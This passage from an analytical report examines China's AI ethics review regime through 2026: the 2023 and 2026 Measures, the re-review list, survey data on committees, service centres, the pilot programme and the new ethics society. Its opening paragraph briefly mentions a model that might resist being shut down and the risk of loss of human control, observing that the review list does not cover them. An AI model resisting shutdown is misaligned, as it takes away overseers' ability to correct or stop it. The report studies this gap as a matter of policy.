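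The list also does not mention dangerous model capabilities, misuse for weapons or loss of human control. A model does not need a second review just because it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or because it might resist being shut down. The new-species item covers research on synthesis, so it probably would not cover a general model that only gives advice on synthesis. No item depends on the computing power used in training or on safety test results.

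The gap is smaller than it looks for public chatbots. Once a chatbot is on the list because of its influence on public opinion, the expert panel must check whether the committee fully assessed its potential ethical risks, which can include misuse and loss of control. The autonomy item is also broad because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so it could cover an AI agent that runs a power grid or defends a computer network. But whether this item applies depends on the setting the developer builds the system for. A powerful general-purpose model that is built for no particular setting and used only inside the company could fall outside both items.

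The science ministry can fill these gaps without new legislation, because Article 25 allows the list to change "according to work requirements". Under Article 40, the ministry is to listen to the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission on important matters of supervision, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that re-review experts could also propose changes. No article sets a date for revising the list or names an event that would require a revision. The 2026 AI Measures kept the same three AI items, according to China Electronics News, although they were an obvious opportunity to add one on dangerous capabilities.

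## Implementation from December 2023 to December 2026

Much less information is public about how the rules work in practice than about what they require. The main evidence is a 2024 survey, some local documents, and official descriptions of a pilot programme that ended on 30 November 2026.

### The platform, local rules and field guidelines

The science ministry runs the national registration platform, and local governments have issued their own documents. Shanghai issued a notice on registration in January 2024, Beijing published draft local rules in November 2024, and Chongqing produced a guide to ethics review in December 2024.

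The authorities have also issued ethics guidelines for particular fields, which Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026) lists among the main steps of recent years. Two of them cover AI ethics risk assessment and generative AI. According to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, cities in the 2026 pilot were to use these two as reference standards.

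New ethics committees were still appearing in 2026. Xinhua's *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026) reported that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Measures, unveiled an academic ethics review committee that summer, along with trial rules on using AI in research. The Measures had taken effect more than two and a half years earlier, though the report doesn't say whether another body had previously reviewed the academy's projects.

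### What a survey found in 2024

The best data come from a survey by Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), reported in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. They sent an online questionnaire to organisations that had run state-funded projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016. Someone responsible for ethics at each organisation filled it in between May and July 2024, about six months after the 2023 Measures took effect. The researchers received 386 replies and kept 313 after removing duplicates and organisations outside fields such as medicine, life sciences and AI.

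| | Surveyed | Had ethics rules or procedures | Had an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health bodies | 53 | 100% | 100% | None |
| Universities | 99 | 94.9% | 86.9% | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 86.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 52.8% | 19.1% | 13 |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and 13 of those committees had fewer than the legal minimum of seven members. A company without a committee was not necessarily breaking the rules, because only companies doing ethically sensitive research must have one, but having a committee that is too small is a clearer breach.

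The answers about risk were much more favourable. Of the organisations, 95.5% said they assessed the ethical risks of their work, including 84 of the 89 companies, and 67 companies said they had a way to monitor those risks. The organisation's committee should provide the method, but most of these companies had no committee, so it is unclear what their assessments consisted of.

About 82% of organisations had held training, mostly lectures and the study of official documents, with little practice in reviewing real cases. But over 30% of companies had never held any. On visits, Xia and colleagues also heard complaints about a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards and weak follow-up of approved projects.

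The company figures cover biomedical firms, so they are weak evidence about AI developers. AI companies might have done worse, since most have less experience of ethics review than drug-testing companies, or better, since algorithm filing gives them a commercial reason to form a committee. The survey is also more than two years old and relied on self-reporting by organisations.

### Is review a formality?

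Zhao, a legal scholar, argued in early 2025 that some ethics reviews in China are a formality and others exist only on paper. Zhao thinks this happens because the rules never settle what AI ethics review is for. The review rests on social norms that are not compulsory, and the resulting ethical judgement has weak binding force. In Zhao's view, AI ethics review makes more sense as a check on whether an innovation is reasonable.

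Zhao proposes requiring fewer reviews and making more use of their results. The 2023 Measures put the word "review" in brackets in the committee's name, which blurs the difference between a general ethics committee and an ethics review committee. Zhao would separate the two and require a review committee only for sensitive research. Reviews would apply to new ways of using AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. Zhao also wants better procedures for correcting problems after a review.

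This could give committees time to examine difficult projects properly. But it depends on a clear definition of sensitive research, which the 2023 Measures lack. Even with one, a company that wants to avoid review would have a reason to classify its work as ordinary.

Zhao's diagnosis is plausible and fits the rubber-stamping that Zhou and colleagues described before the Measures took effect. The survey can't confirm it, because it counted committees and procedures but didn't assess the quality of decisions. A better test would be to measure how often committees reject AI projects or demand changes, and how often expert panels overrule the committees.

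There is no known public count of those decisions, or of registered committees, expert re-reviews of AI projects or punished violations. Some activity may have gone unpublished, since organisations report to a government platform and committees have no duty to publish their decisions. An authority could also punish a company under data protection law without mentioning ethics review.

### The 2026 AI Measures

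The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the work on separate rules for AI. The draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, appeared in August 2025. The internet regulator, which had no part in issuing the 2023 Measures, helped write it.

The final text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (MIIT and nine other departments, 2026), or the 2026 AI Measures, is dated 20 March 2026 and formally took effect that day. The ministry announced it two weeks later, on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

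| Point | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must form a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Refers to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures |
| Review criteria | Five | Six, with privacy now separate |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from intended use |
| Service centres | Could review projects and carry out re-reviews | Can do both, but not for the same project |
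| Laws named for punishing violations | Law on Progress of Science and Technology | Adds the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |
| Detailed rules by provinces and ministries | Required | Optional |

The change to the risk assessment matters most for powerful general models. Criminals could use a chatbot to write malware even though its intended use may be harmless. The draft would have required the developer to assess that misuse in its application. The final text no longer expressly requires this, but its list of materials is not exhaustive and a committee can still raise the question.

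The three additional laws all provide for fines, so they could make penalties heavier. But the 2026 AI Measures, like the 2023 Measures, set no fine of their own for skipping an ethics review.

The 2026 AI Measures cover AI research and development in China that may create the kinds of risk named in the 2023 Measures, and they add risks to human dignity to that list. The 2023 Measures continue to apply to matters the AI Measures do not address, such as the two-thirds vote.

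The committee must concentrate on six questions:

- **Human wellbeing:** Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable for its benefits?
- **Fairness:** Are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and do they prevent discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"?
- **Control and trustworthiness:** Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference, and can users guide it and intervene?
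- **Transparency:** Does the developer disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and use effective methods to make it easier to explain?
- **Traceability:** Do logs record what happened to the data, algorithms and models at each stage?
- **Privacy:** Do the developers protect private data well enough when they collect, store and use it?

These questions are more specific than the principles listed in the 2023 Measures. A committee reviewing the hiring algorithm from the earlier example would now have to ask whether recruiters can overrule it and whether the company keeps records of how it was built. But the 2026 AI Measures still set no minimum standard for the answers.

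Several changes make the procedure faster. An applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee has seven working days to decide again. Organisations working together on a project can recognise each other's reviews. In an emergency, the committee generally has 36 hours for its own review if the project also needs expert re-review.

### Outside service centres

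Provincial authorities and ministries can now set up AI ethics review and service centres, run by existing organisations with full-time staff. A company with no ethics committee, or an inadequate one, commissions a centre to review its projects. The centres also offer training and advice, which should help small companies that struggle to find seven suitable committee members.

A centre may be more independent than an in-house committee because its staff don't work for the company whose product they are reviewing. But the company commissions the centre, and the Measures don't specify who pays or whether a company can go to another centre after a refusal. The authorities can also entrust a centre with expert re-review. Unlike the draft, the Measures ban a centre from doing both the initial review and the re-review of the same project, which prevents it from checking its own work.

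### Does every AI developer need a committee?

The Chinese text of the new rules doesn't clearly require every AI developer to have its own committee, though some commentators say it does. For example, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an English translation, states that "all universities, research institutions, and companies engaged in AI development" must establish one.

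Under Article 9, organisations engaged in AI activities should set up a committee "in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 Measures. The Chinese text of Article 4, from the Ministry of Science and Technology, limits the duty to organisations whose research is ethically sensitive.

Other provisions of the 2023 Measures weigh against reading Article 9 as a duty on everyone that uses Article 4 only for the details, although the grammar allows it. On that reading, the reference to Article 4 would add very little, because Article 9 itself deals with staff, offices, funding and independence, and Article 10 refers to other articles for the committee's membership and charter. Article 12 also provides a route for organisations that have not set up a committee, without treating them as being in breach.

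The better reading is therefore that the old condition still applies, and an AI company needs its own committee only if its research is sensitive. This is close to what Zhao recommended. The difference between the two readings matters less in practice than it seems, because any project within the scope of the 2026 AI Measures needs a review, and a company without a committee can use a service centre.

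### The exemption for filed services

The AI re-review list has the three AI items from the 2023 list, and the industry and science ministries can change it. The exemption changed more than the list. Article 26 waives expert re-review for AI activities already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI services, provided those controls cover ethics.

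Article 26 expressly names algorithm filing, which removes some of the doubt about it. But the article describes ethics as "a condition for approval" and "regulatory content" without making clear whether both are required. If both were, the mention of filing would have almost no effect, because filing involves no approval. The more natural reading is that ethics only has to be part of what the regulator supervises. The ministry explained in China Electronics News that the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

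This probably means the Hangzhou chatbot in the earlier example needs no second review once the company has filed its service, as long as the filing rules cover ethics. The company's committee or a service centre must still review the chatbot.

The exemption could remove many of the best-known AI products from expert re-review, since public chatbots and news feeds are the services most likely to need filing. The panels would then mainly review systems outside the internet rules, such as self-driving software or devices that connect to the brain.

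Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. No article of the 2026 AI Measures contains this requirement, though the internet regulator could ask for such proof under its own rules.

### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot to test the new system. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the pilot began in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, and the reasons for it included algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. Each province was to nominate one or two cities by 20 May, and the pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November.

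The cities had to help organisations form committees, explore setting up service centres and carry out real reviews. SESEC reports that the programme as a whole was to produce more than five technical standards and a database of ethics risk cases. Provincial authorities had to hold at least three expert re-reviews, and the ministries would use the experience to update the re-review list. The ministry was to track progress monthly and reward places that did well by giving them publicity, funding and favourable policies.

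On 26 August, the ministry said at a press conference that it was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities, according to the Beijing News report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of projects reviewed or the reviewers' decisions.

The target of three re-reviews is low for a six-month programme, which suggests the ministry did not expect many cases. Meeting it should still give provinces some experience of running a panel. The cities were to submit summary reports after the pilot ended. If the ministry publishes them, they could provide the first real figures on how the AI procedure works.

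### The national ethics society

The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics was founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, more than four and a half years after the 2022 Opinions called for it. The China Association for Science and Technology supervises it, and Fudan hosts its secretariat. Its first president is Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University. The society plans to work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice and train people, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

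The society could help with some of the problems found in the 2024 survey. Only 55 of the 313 organisations had discussed ethics governance with a professional association or similar body, and only one of those 55 was a company. But the society cannot approve projects or punish violations, so its influence will depend on whether committees and regulators use its standards.

At the founding meeting, Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that science and technology ethics lacks action, not consensus. Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports Jiang's explanation that technology changes faster than the rules, and that ethical principles are hard to apply without specific measures. Jiang wanted markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government concentrates on the most important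 prohibitions.
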